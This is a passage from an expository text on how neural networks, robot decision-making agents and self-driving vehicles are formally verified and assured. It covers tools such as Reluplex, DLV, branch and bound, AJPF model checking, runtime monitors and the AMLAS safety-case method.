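*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified gaps in this proof. For instance, the proof did not show that a property that fails always has a counterexample short enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange repaired the gaps and proved that the problem remains hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output.

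NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues, working at Stanford, also built Reluplex, a tool that often did much better. It adapts a standard algorithm for linear inequalities so that a unit's input and output may be temporarily inconsistent, and it repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into its two modes only after repairing that unit five times.

Reluplex's developers tested it on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs, describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and 300 ReLU units, which in principle allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex often had to consider the two modes separately for only about a tenth of the units before the rest were settled. It proved that 42 of the networks never give the advisory "clear of conflict" when the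 other aircraft is directly ahead in certain specified situations. It also proved local robustness around one test input for changes of up to 0.025, and found an adversarial example at 0.05. In one network, it found a counterexample that confirmed a fault already seen in simulation.

In another case, the proof tool worked correctly but the requirement needed correcting. The requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

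### Search at Oxford and encoding at Imperial

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues at Oxford, describes a tool called DLV and was presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference in 2017. DLV can't check each of the infinitely many pictures around a given one, so it exhaustively searches a finite set of steps between them. Large steps can skip over a mistake, so DLV repeats the search in deeper layers of the network, using steps that refine those in the previous layer.

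Their smallest experiment shows why searching the hidden layers helps. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 20 units to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. DLV examined the region around the point (3.59, 1.11), allowing each coordinate to vary by 1. The nine points it checked in the input layer all had the same label, although the region also contained points with the other label. DLV found one of these when it moved to the first hidden layer and varied two units there.

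They then applied it to networks for recognising images:

| Images | Parameters in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 600,810 | For most digits, the label changed after DLV altered at most 100 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer |
| CIFAR-10: small colour pictures, 32 × 32 pixels | 1,250,858 | DLV took between seconds and 20 minutes per picture to find an adversarial example |
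| ImageNet: colour photographs, 224 × 224 pixels | 138,357,544 | One street sign became a "bird house"; DLV found no mistake for another after altering 20,000 values |

On German traffic signs, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30. It took only seconds to alter a speed limit of 80 so that the network classified it as a limit of 30, with 99% confidence.

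DLV was good at finding mistakes, but a "safe" result was a weaker guarantee than it sounded. Katz and colleagues objected that such a result depends on the assumption that the finite set of points represents the whole region, since the network could behave irregularly between them. Huang and colleagues answered that digital pictures are discrete. Each colour value in a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, so sufficiently small steps miss nothing. But they acknowledged that searching in steps that small is impractical. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Oxford researchers later made the search more manageable with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising paths, and used Lipschitz constants to justify the step size. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, so researchers can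 use it to show that no mistake occurs between two neighbouring points.

At Imperial, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, avoided the gaps between points by turning the whole network into inequalities. For a unit with total z and output y, they add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and choose a number M larger than any value the unit can take:

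y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − δ)

These inequalities force y to equal z when δ is 0, meaning the unit is active, and force y to be 0 when δ is 1. A commercial optimiser can then search for an input and a set of modes that satisfy all the inequalities and break the requirement.

They tested this on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network had four inputs (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) and three hidden layers of 16 units. They wrote four requirements about which way the controller should push. The optimiser found no violation of three of them. It took under a second to find a violation of the fourth, a state near the left-hand end of the track in which the controller pushed the wrong way. Testing might have taken much longer to find that state. Checking a network for a harder balancing task took up to 47 seconds. The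 inequalities are still used, but later versions replace M with separate upper and lower limits for each unit, which makes the problem easier to solve.

### Branch and bound

In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues showed that Reluplex and several other tools were all forms of branch and bound, differing in how they calculate bounds and what they split. This made it possible to combine the tools' best parts. An early version, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), set out the general algorithm. Most of the researchers were at Oxford, in engineering and statistics rather than computer science, and one was at DeepMind.

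Of 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, their best method settled 98.40% within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours. Reluplex used a slower program to solve its linear inequalities, which slightly exaggerates the new method's advantage, but much of the gain clearly came from better choices about where to split.

That method split the range of an input, as in the hand proof. This works with five inputs but not with the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, since halving the range of one pixel hardly changes anything. For images, Bunel and colleagues instead split a ReLU unit into its two modes, choosing the unit that a quick estimate suggested would improve the bound most. They tested this on two digit-recognition networks, with 1,226 and 4,804 ReLU units. Reluplex and several other tools settled none of the easier properties within 100 seconds. The new method did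 best overall, although a version of the mixed-integer approach used at Imperial narrowly beat it on the hardest properties of the smaller network.

Later papers kept the branch-and-bound framework but changed its components. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) improves the algorithms for bounding and splitting, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) bounds several units together. The hand proof shows why this helps, because the interval bound failed there by treating two related units separately.

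### Training networks that are easier to verify

Researchers at DeepMind in London, including Bunel, trained networks for which a simple proof works, instead of looking for better proofs about existing networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses the interval bounds from the hand proof, even though they are loose. For each training picture, the program calculates bounds on the outputs for every picture within ε, then adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error that the bounds allow. Training thus favours weights for which the interval bound is close to the true maximum. The method was fast and outperformed more sophisticated ones on three standard sets of small images.

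Interval bounds without splitting are an example of incomplete verification, which may fail to prove a true property but never proves a false one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, says that research now concentrates on incomplete methods because complete ones need so much computation. It also describes networks designed to give a certificate with each answer. If no output score can change by more than L times the change in the input, and the winning score leads by m, then changing the answer requires changing the input by at least m/(2L). With scores of 0.9 for "person" and 0.5 for "clear", and L = 2, no input change smaller than 0.1 can alter the robot's answer.

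A certificate applies to only one set of weights, so it must be recalculated after retraining. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that certified robustness varies widely among networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training.

The certifying program can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults that its authors found in the design and code of earlier certifiers while proving a new one correct. Milner designed LCF with much the same concern in mind.

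### Reliability and uncertain weights

Local robustness concerns one picture at a time. A hospital would also want to know how often the network will be wrong in use, which depends on the pictures the robot encounters. Suppose tests show that the network labels 99% of daytime pictures correctly but only 80% of those taken at night. If nine in ten trips are by day, it is right 97.1% of the time overall. If the hospital then moves the robot to the night shift, the figure falls to 80%, although the network hasn't changed. Researchers at Liverpool, where Huang later worked, have used testing and reliability assessment to study how networks perform in use. One testing method looks for inputs that put each unit into both of its modes, much as a software tester tries to run both branches of every "if" statement. This can't prove that the network makes no mistakes, but it can be used on networks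 that are too large for a complete proof.

Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford also worked on guarantees for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. A property may then hold for some of the possible weights and not others, so the verifier calculates the probability that it holds. Suppose y = w × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), where x is between −1 and 1 and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2. The requirement that y never exceeds 1.5 holds whenever w is at most 1.5, which has a probability of two thirds. For a real network, the calculation must cover a very large number of weights at once. The result also depends on the distribution that training produced, which may not represent the network's uncertainty well.

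### Vehicle and the embedding gap

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a network's numbers and the real problem. For example, the engineer responsible for the hospital robot thinks in metres, but the network may receive distances on a scale from 0 to 1. If the sensor's range is five metres, "a person within one metre" becomes "an input of at most 0.2". If someone later fits a sensor with a range of ten metres, an input of 0.2 means two metres, and the old proof about 0.2 no longer matches the requirement, though nothing in the proof shows this.

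Vehicle, a specification language from Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde, lets the user write a requirement once, in ordinary units, along with the conversion to the network's scale. The example in *Vehicle* (2024) is a car controller whose safety conditions are in metres. The Vehicle compiler translates the specification into one form for training the network and another for a verifier. Once the verifier has succeeded, Vehicle exports the result to an interactive theorem prover, where an engineer can combine it with proofs about the rest of the car. The original version exported only to Agda, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this to other provers.

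This idea is modest but valuable, because a proof about a network is of little use to an engineer who can't connect it to the machine. The idea doesn't remove every mismatch, though. *Vehicle* (2022) points out that the specification uses exact fractions while networks use rounded arithmetic, and that rounding has led some verifiers to give unsound results.

### Stable and wrong

A network can be locally robust without being safe, though much of this research treats local robustness as a kind of safety. For example, a network that labels every picture "clear" is robust at every distance, because no change to a picture can alter its label, but a robot relying on it would drive into people in its path.

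Carefully trained networks can fail in a similar way. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a network for handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, it was guaranteed to give the correct label despite any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits, such as turning a 3 into a 5. The network kept its original answers, as guaranteed. On digits the researchers had altered by hand, its answers matched people's only 12% of the time.

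The theorem was true, but it relied on the assumption that a small change in pixels leaves the subject of a picture the same. In a real scene, a child appearing at the far end of the corridor may change only a few pixels, while dimming the lights changes every pixel even though nobody has moved. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple counts as no bigger a change than adding random speckle. They also proved that constructing a measure of distance between pictures without this flaw is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had such a measure could label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled one.

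One reply from verification researchers is that the network was certified for too large an ε. Huang and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that image recognition has no formal specification in the usual sense. Their definition of safety requires a region in which a person would give every picture the same label, and it leaves the choice of region to the user. The reply has some support, since at ε = 0.3 the hand-made alterations changed people's answers for only 26% of digits, compared with 88% at 0.4. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more prone to this kind of error than ordinary ones, so reducing ε doesn't solve the problem.

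Another reply is to choose more realistic changes. Huang and colleagues intended their method to cover scratches, camera angles and weather as well as pixel noise. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of permitted changes for security reasons should describe at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would be limited to those changes. More realistic changes would improve the specifications, but someone would still have to think of the ones that matter.

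The best reply to this objection is that these tools can prove properties other than robustness. The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are physical quantities such as speeds and angles, so they can be used to state a real safety requirement, such as "never advise clear of conflict when an aircraft is directly ahead". The objection is therefore strongest against networks that interpret images, because nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like. For those networks, robustness is better seen as a minimum requirement, since a network that mistakes a red light for a green one after a single pixel changes is unfit to drive a car.

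A proof usually covers only the inputs close to a single image. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers would ideally like to understand robustness around every relevant input, but most verifiers check one input at a time. Kwiatkowska concluded that networks that keep learning in use will need monitoring while they run, as well as proofs beforehand.

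Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that claims of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks, because users expect more than the certificates provide. Cohn's advice about the word "verified" also applies to "certified", so a supplier who calls a network "certified" should state which inputs, changes and property the certificate covers.

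## Proving what a robot will decide to do

Even if the hospital robot's network labels every picture correctly, the robot still has to decide what to do next. If someone is in the corridor, it could wait, back away or take another route, and the best choice may depend on how urgently the ward needs the medicines. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues, at Liverpool and later at Manchester, put a robot's important decisions in a small program, separate from its sensors and motors, and prove that the program chooses acceptably. For the rest of the robot, they rely on control engineering, testing and monitoring.

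A rational agent is a small program that makes a robot's high-level choices from explicit beliefs, goals and plans, so an engineer can find out why it chose something as well as what it chose. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that breaks the speed limit. Its agent may have a false belief about the limit, or it may have calculated that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident. Both can look the same to a bystander, but the false belief is a fault and the decision to avoid an accident may not be.

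### Beliefs, goals and plans

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual design, as applied to a road vehicle. Feedback controllers at the bottom continuously adjust speed and steering. The rational agent at the top never handles raw measurements. A program between them turns a stream of distance readings into a statement for the agent, such as "close enough to the vehicle ahead", and turns the agent's instructions, such as "switch on automatic steering", into commands for the controllers.

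A belief here is just a statement stored in the agent's memory, and a goal is a statement that the agent tries to make true. A plan lists actions, along with the goals and beliefs that must be present before the agent may use it. The hospital robot's agent might have two plans:

- if the goal is "medicines delivered" and there is a belief "way clear", drive on
- if the goal is "medicines delivered" and there is a belief "person near", wait

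The agent repeatedly takes in new beliefs, selects a plan whose conditions are met and carries out the plan's actions. Dennis and her colleagues write such agents in Gwendolen, a programming language designed to make them verifiable.

AJPF, a model checker that extends a NASA tool called Java PathFinder, checks the agents. Most model checkers require someone to write a model of the program first. AJPF runs the agent's actual code, which removes one of the gaps between descriptions that Cohn warned about. The agent's surroundings still need a model, but it can be a crude one in which, at each point, any of the listed perceptions may be present or absent and any of the listed messages may arrive. AJPF tries one combination, follows the program from there, then goes back and tries the others, until it has covered every state the program can reach.

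This catches cases that a tester may not think of. For example, if a visitor has just stepped out of a doorway, "person near" may enter the robot's memory before the translating program has deleted "way clear". Both plans then match, and an agent that takes the first match will drive at the visitor. AJPF would find this case because it tries both beliefs together. The programmer could add "no person near" to the conditions of the first plan and run the check again. Each extra perception doubles the number of combinations, however, so state-space explosion is again a problem.

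### One property, from English to logic

Kamali and colleagues applied the method to platoons, in which a professional driver leads a line of vehicles and the others follow automatically, normally about five metres apart. The law still required a responsible person in every vehicle. To join the middle of a platoon, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader signals another vehicle to open a gap of about 17 metres, then sends its agreement to the joining vehicle. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane by hand, then automatic speed control takes over, followed by automatic steering.

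One safety requirement is that a vehicle must start changing lane only after the leader has agreed. For the case in which agreement never comes, a slightly simplified version of the formula is:

□(G join ∧ ¬B agreed) → □¬D change_lane

The symbol □ means "at every step", which was written as G in the corridor proof. In this formula, G means that the agent has a goal, B that it believes something and D that it does something. The formula means that if the agent always has the goal of joining and never believes that the leader has agreed, it never initiates a lane change. The plan for changing lane already requires the leader's agreement, but the check also covers everything else in the program that might trigger the action. AJPF took about 12 hours to confirm that the agent has the property.

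The researchers verified several other properties, including that the agent never turns on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle ahead. They also proved that it starts the lane change once the leader agrees, which rules out an agent that is safe only because it never does anything.

AJPF can't check deadlines, and it is too slow to check a whole platoon. The team therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, which handles systems with clocks. They modelled a leader and three followers, and reduced each agent to the messages and commands it sends and receives. Among other properties, Uppaal verified in less than three seconds that the gap has opened before any vehicle receives permission to join, and that a completed joining manoeuvre takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The 50 and 90 second limits depend on engineers' estimates of how long each step takes.

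Kamali and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their two separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole system. Each agent's beliefs must concern only its own checks, and no requirement may mix beliefs with deadlines, as "the agent believes it will finish within five seconds" would. The simplified surroundings used in AJPF must also allow everything that can happen in the real ones. For instance, if the real radio delivers a message within three seconds, the simplified radio may deliver it after any delay, so a property that holds for every delay also holds for the real radio. The researchers built the Uppaal model by hand, so the combined result also depends on whether that model describes the agents correctly.

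A later paper, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018), added a model of road space. The model distinguishes a vehicle's "reservation", the space it needs to operate safely, from its "claim" on space in another lane. When the agent decides a lane change is safe, the claim becomes a reservation.

The verified code in the 2016 study left out procedures for keeping a platoon safe when messages are delayed, and for dissolving it when the delay is too long. The team wanted to include them, but adding them made the agent so complex that AJPF could not verify any property. The omission is serious because delayed messages are an obvious danger to vehicles travelling five metres apart.

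The properties also concern what the agent believes, which may be false. If a faulty radio wrongly reports an agreement, the agent will start the lane change and the theorem will still hold. Kamali and colleagues rightly claim only that the agent never deliberately chooses an unsafe option.

### Rules of the air, and what to do when rules run out

Platoons are new, so the researchers had to work out most of the requirements themselves. Aviation already has detailed rules that pilots must pass an examination on. For example, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. Fisher and his colleagues therefore suggest checking an autonomous aircraft's software against what a pilot has to know. They report a study in which researchers formally verified the agent of an unmanned aircraft against a subset of the rules of the air. Such a proof can be more thorough than a written examination,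 which only samples a pilot's knowledge, because it covers every situation that the agent can represent.

However, examiners leave out whatever they can assume of any human being. Nobody tests whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off, but a program will not treat this as a fault unless someone designs it to. Pilots also have what they call airmanship, the experience and judgement to deal with situations that no rule covers. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider compliance with the rules necessary but not sufficient, and they divide an autonomous system into three layers:

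- reactions: fast responses to the surroundings, as in an autopilot
- rules: explicit regulations for normal situations, such as the rules of the air
- principles: priorities for situations in which no rule applies, or in which obeying one would do harm

Suppose an unmanned aircraft is about to crash, and it can come down only on a town or in an uninhabited area that a rule forbids it to enter. It should break the rule and tell air traffic control. The rules layer can't make that choice, so the principles layer needs a ranking in which harming people is worse than entering forbidden airspace.

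In 2014 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues Blum and Liu described a robot that used an internal model to predict the consequences of its possible actions for itself and for another robot that stood in for a human. It then acted to keep the "human" out of danger. When two "humans" needed help at the same time, the robot was sometimes too indecisive to save either. This can easily happen when a robot compares its options afresh at every moment, because the "human" who seems easier to save may change as everyone moves. Requiring the robot to finish one rescue before considering another would help, and that rule is simple enough to write down and check.

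By 2016, Dennis, Fisher and others had verified the ethical choices of an unmanned aircraft that used a simple ranking of outcomes when it had no rule to follow. Winfield joined Dennis, Fisher and Bremner for a 2019 paper on verifiable ethical reasoning in robots. Both projects applied model checking to the code of a rational agent. This can prove that the agent never picks an option it believes is worse than another available option, but not that its predictions are accurate or its ranking is right. Fisher and colleagues deliberately leave it to others to say what makes a decision good, and they list how to specify ethical reasoning as an open problem.

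### A proof, a simulation and ten volunteers

A robot can make the correct decision and still fail at the task because its hand slips or its sensors miss something. Webster, Western and colleagues from Liverpool and Bristol investigated this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016). They used BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands parts to a person so that they can assemble a table together. BERT 2 should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers studied the handover with a formal model, a simulation and physical experiments, and compared the results. They wanted a success rate, so they used PRISM for the formal model instead of AJPF. They set a target of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

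| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM model | about 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 out of 100 |
| Experiments with 10 volunteers | 88 out of 100 |

In the PRISM model, the robot easily met the factory target, but in the experiments it fell short. The model's figure was high because it assumed that the person always behaved correctly and that each sensor was right a guessed 95% of the time. All three sensors would then be right together about 86% of the time, and the modelled robot could keep checking for up to 100 seconds. If the readings are independent, the chance of six failed checks in a row is less than one in 100,000. But seven of the 12 failures in the experiments happened because a volunteer pulled too gently for the pressure sensor to register. Someone who pulls too gently once will probably do so again a moment later, so repeated checks help much less than the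 model implied.

The model also left out the possibility that the robot would drop the object. The researchers noticed this only when they saw the simulated robot drop it, which happened in 20% of attempts. When they programmed the real robot to pick up and carry the object 100 times, it dropped the object only three times.

Webster and colleagues then adjusted the simulation to match the observed failures, ran it 500 times, and also revised the PRISM model. All three methods now gave similar success rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had used the experimental results to adjust the other two methods, and they acknowledge that it somewhat overstates the simulation's accuracy. Predicting the success rate with new volunteers would be a stronger test. The original ten had all practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight had experience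 of robotics, so hospital patients would probably do worse.

### Monitors and self-certification

No one can foresee every way a robot may fail, so the Liverpool group also proposes to keep checking it while it is in use. A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a running system and reports or blocks breaches of a rule. It needs far less computation than a model checker because it checks only what the system is doing, rather than everything it could do. It is also simpler than the system it watches, so it is easier to verify. But it may detect a breach too late to prevent harm, such as after the robot has hit someone.

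In 2018 Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, proposed a robot that monitors whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it. Despite the name, the robot would not issue itself a new certificate. Its rational agent would use four models, covering the robot's components, the safety limits, its tasks and how it should deal with people. For instance, if a sensor's reporting rate fell from the required 20 times a second to ten, the agent could stop relying on it and alert the operator. Wrong readings that arrive on time are harder to detect.

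Their worked example is an unmanned aircraft that must send its flight status to the ground at least once a second. Its model of itself includes the statement:

working(antenna) ⇔ can send ∧ can receive

When the antenna is damaged, the agent records that it isn't working. In the example, the monitor then concludes that the aircraft can't send and warns the agent of a safety failure. But the formula implies only that the aircraft can't both send and receive, so it may still be able to send. The proposal allows for this at the next stage, when the agent checks whether only reception has failed, looks for another way to communicate and, if there is none, makes an emergency landing. The error still shows how easily a one-line specification can go wrong. The researchers expected to write the first monitors by hand, because extracting the rules automatically from long safety documents would be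 extremely complex.

Leahy and colleagues, including Fisher and Dennis, point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened, but can't decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether. The agent needs a plan for that, and someone has to verify the plan. Ideally, they would like an autonomous system to update its own verification as conditions change, though they note that someone would then have to verify the part that does the updating.

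### Seven kinds of machine

Fisher and colleagues wrote their 2020 paper as a roadmap for regulators, engineers and researchers, and tried out the three layers on seven kinds of machine. Their ratings show where certification would be hardest:

| System | Complexity of decisions | Potential harm | Existing regulation in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | low | none | low |
| Automated trading system | low | high | low to medium |
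| Driverless train | medium | very high | high |
| Unmanned aircraft | high | very high | medium |
| Self-driving car | high | high | low to medium |
| Personal assistant software | very high | low to medium | low |
| Home assistant robot | very high | medium | low |

Trains are the most favourable case for verification, because tracks and barriers prevent most unexpected events. An automated underground line in Nuremberg had run for over a decade without an accident. Trading systems make simple decisions, but they interact with other firms' secret trading programs, which nobody can model accurately. The researchers therefore conclude that strong verification of trading systems is infeasible.

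Personal assistant software is the closest of the seven to a general-purpose system. Fisher and colleagues recommend runtime monitors for it, which could block payments above a set amount, report calls to unknown numbers and stop dangerous sequences of commands to household devices. These precautions are sensible but cover only harms that someone can describe in advance. A monitor with a payment limit would not detect a polite email that ruins a friendship, although the researchers mention damage to personal relations as a risk.

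They also ask regulators to be more precise. Existing standards rely on people to interpret them sensibly. An air traffic system could satisfy a requirement to prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft, so regulators would have to state how much traffic it must handle. Certification is harder still for robots that learn. If a home robot learns a new behaviour, someone or something must check that behaviour against the regulations, either while the robot is out of service or quickly enough for it to keep working.

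### Systems without a separate decision-maker

All the proofs about agents depend on a decision-maker that engineers can separate from the rest of the machine and read. A system trained end to end has no such part. In a car, for example, a single neural network might turn camera images directly into steering and braking. Engineers can't check whether it believes that the platoon's leader has agreed, because no weight is labelled as that belief. The property that AJPF verified in 12 hours therefore can't be stated for this network, so a faster model checker would not help.

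One answer is to add a governor, a separate component that assesses a system's proposed actions and blocks those that break its rules. The idea goes back at least to Ronald Arkin's 2008 work on military robots. In the hospital, a large network could propose each movement, and a small verified agent could reject any that would bring the robot too close to a person detected by a separate laser scanner. The proof would cover only the governor, so the size of the network would not matter. This is a good answer for physical hazards that a simple sensor can detect, especially if the machine can safely stop.

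It works less well if the governor depends on the network for its information, because the governor will then miss anyone the network misses. Stopping is also not always safe, as with an aircraft in flight. A governor also lacks much of the appeal of rational agents, since it can show that the system will not take certain actions but not why the network proposed the others. And it would not stop the hospital's language model from logging deliveries too early unless someone had already written a rule about what counts as a delivery.

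Leahy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing work on verifying decisions dealt with relatively simple decisions in well-understood systems. They considered the problem still unsolved for systems that contain opaque AI components, because those components may be huge and may keep changing, and any assumptions about their data will very likely be wrong.

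## Safety cases for self-driving vehicles

Hospitals can delay using a robot they have doubts about until researchers solve these problems, but car makers have already put neural networks on public roads, and somebody has to decide which vehicles may drive there. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) concludes that nobody can yet expect formal proofs of safety for AI systems this complex, and that any approach will have to rely on data.

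Assurance engineers, whose strongest British group is at York, would say that a proof alone cannot show that a car is safe. A car can hurt people because its brakes are worn, because the sun has dazzled its camera or because its passenger has misunderstood what it can do, and no single proof or test covers all of these. Somebody therefore has to explain, hazard by hazard, why the whole vehicle is acceptably safe where people will use it.

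### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim in a safety case is a statement that could be false, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians on country roads in daylight". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test result, a proof or an inspection record. The argument, which engineers find the easiest part to leave out, explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a detector found 990 of the 1,000 pedestrians in a set of test photographs. This result supports the claim about braking only if the photographs resemble the roads where the car will drive, the ten people missed were not all children, and the brakes respond quickly enough after a detection. The engineer has to write down each of these conditions as a further claim, then either support it or record it as an assumption. In the goal structuring notation, the claims form a tree with the main claim at the top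 and the evidence at the bottom, so a reader can spot a branch that has no evidence beneath it.

Few companies publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, a neural network uses the camera image to classify whether it is a pedestrian, and if so the car brakes at full force. The Swedish team identified two hazards. The network may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake. It may also mistake something else, such as a traffic cone, for a pedestrian, and the sudden braking that follows can also be fatal and cannot be prevented by the driver. A developer who counted only missed pedestrians could lower that count by making the network more sensitive, but the car would then brake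 unnecessarily more often.

The claim in the paper's title covers only a very restricted setting inside the simulator. Borg and colleagues state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### A pedestrian detector, stage by stage

SMIRK's developers followed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a learned component while developing the component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the York method in six stages, each of which ends with part of the safety argument. The stages involve 34 documents, data sets and other items, and engineers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

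In the first stage, engineers decide how much of the vehicle's safety depends on the component. For example, the detector might have to identify and correctly locate anyone on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. A second sensor or an attentive driver would make safety depend less on the detector, although engineers must allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

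The second stage turns this requirement into measurable quantities. The detector might have to detect a person with at least 93% accuracy and place them within five pixels of their true position, in any expected light and whatever their posture. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and the requirements they write down, and consider it very hard to formalise a complete set of requirements for an open setting such as a road. Simple error counts can also mislead, because reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70.

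A detector with 93% accuracy per frame may still be adequate, because the car sees each pedestrian in many successive frames. In one of the York examples, the detector has to be right in only 80% of frames, because the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. If the errors were independent, a majority of five frames would be right about 94% of the time. But errors in successive frames, like those in BERT 2's repeated sensor readings, are not independent. A detector that misses a man in a dark coat will probably miss him again a tenth of a second later. Borg and colleagues addressed this by requiring that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one frame.

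Data comes next, and it must be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled, complete and suitably balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Pedestrians vary much more than road signs. Engineers have to find the missing combinations and explain why each gap is acceptable. Some gaps are unavoidable because it would be too dangerous to film, for example, young children running in front of fast cars. A simulator can supply such scenes, but engineers then have to show that it is realistic enough. SMIRK's developers found that simulated data was especially weak as a source of non-pedestrian objects.

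The engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train the network on the first and test it on the second. Other people collect the third to try to make the network fail, and the developers never see it. If they did, they could fix the particular failures in that set without fixing the general weakness.

In the fourth stage, the developers choose a type of model, train several candidates and keep a log of their decisions. If the best candidate fails in bright sunlight, they may have to go back and collect more sunny pictures. The type of model affects how easily anyone can check it. For instance, a self-driving car could use a decision tree to predict what other drivers will do. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about measurements such as speed, lane and distance to the next turning. An engineer can read every branch, and a program can check a rule such as "if a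 car brakes harder before a turning, the predicted chance that it will turn never falls". Trees work well with a handful of measurements but poorly with camera pictures, so the detector will still need a neural network.

Independent testers then run the chosen network on the hidden data, and they may add formal proofs. Hawkins and colleagues accept robustness proofs as evidence but caution that a user can infer little about how the network will perform in rain from a guarantee against pixel changes below 0.06.

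In the last stage, engineers put the network into the vehicle and test the two together. The vehicle also has to check that the assumptions behind the safety case still hold. If the engineers assumed daylight, the car should measure the light and hand control to a human driver when it gets too dark. SMIRK has a related precaution, a "safety cage" that rejects pictures unlike those in its training data.

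AMLAS covers the detector thoroughly but assumes that the safety requirements for the whole vehicle are correct. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE, companion guidance that York later published on an entire autonomous system in its surroundings. A harder problem is that AMLAS needs a component with a specific function, and a car driven by a single end-to-end network has no separate pedestrian detector to which the first stage could assign a requirement.

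The University of York's SAFER-ADS project received £460,000 from ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to study how large, general AI models could drive safely in simulation, according to the university's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025). Simon Burton's team plans to study what happens to safety arguments as they move from narrow tasks, such as classifying objects, to broader ones. The team also intends to produce a safety case that fits existing car standards. The grant is small for a question this large, but it is notable because it funds safety-case engineers through a programme whose director wants AI with "quantitative safety guarantees".

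### How far would a car have to drive?

It would be more direct to drive the car and count the deaths. Suppose that the probability of a fatal crash is r in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, an assessor needs a record so clean that a car with rate r would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

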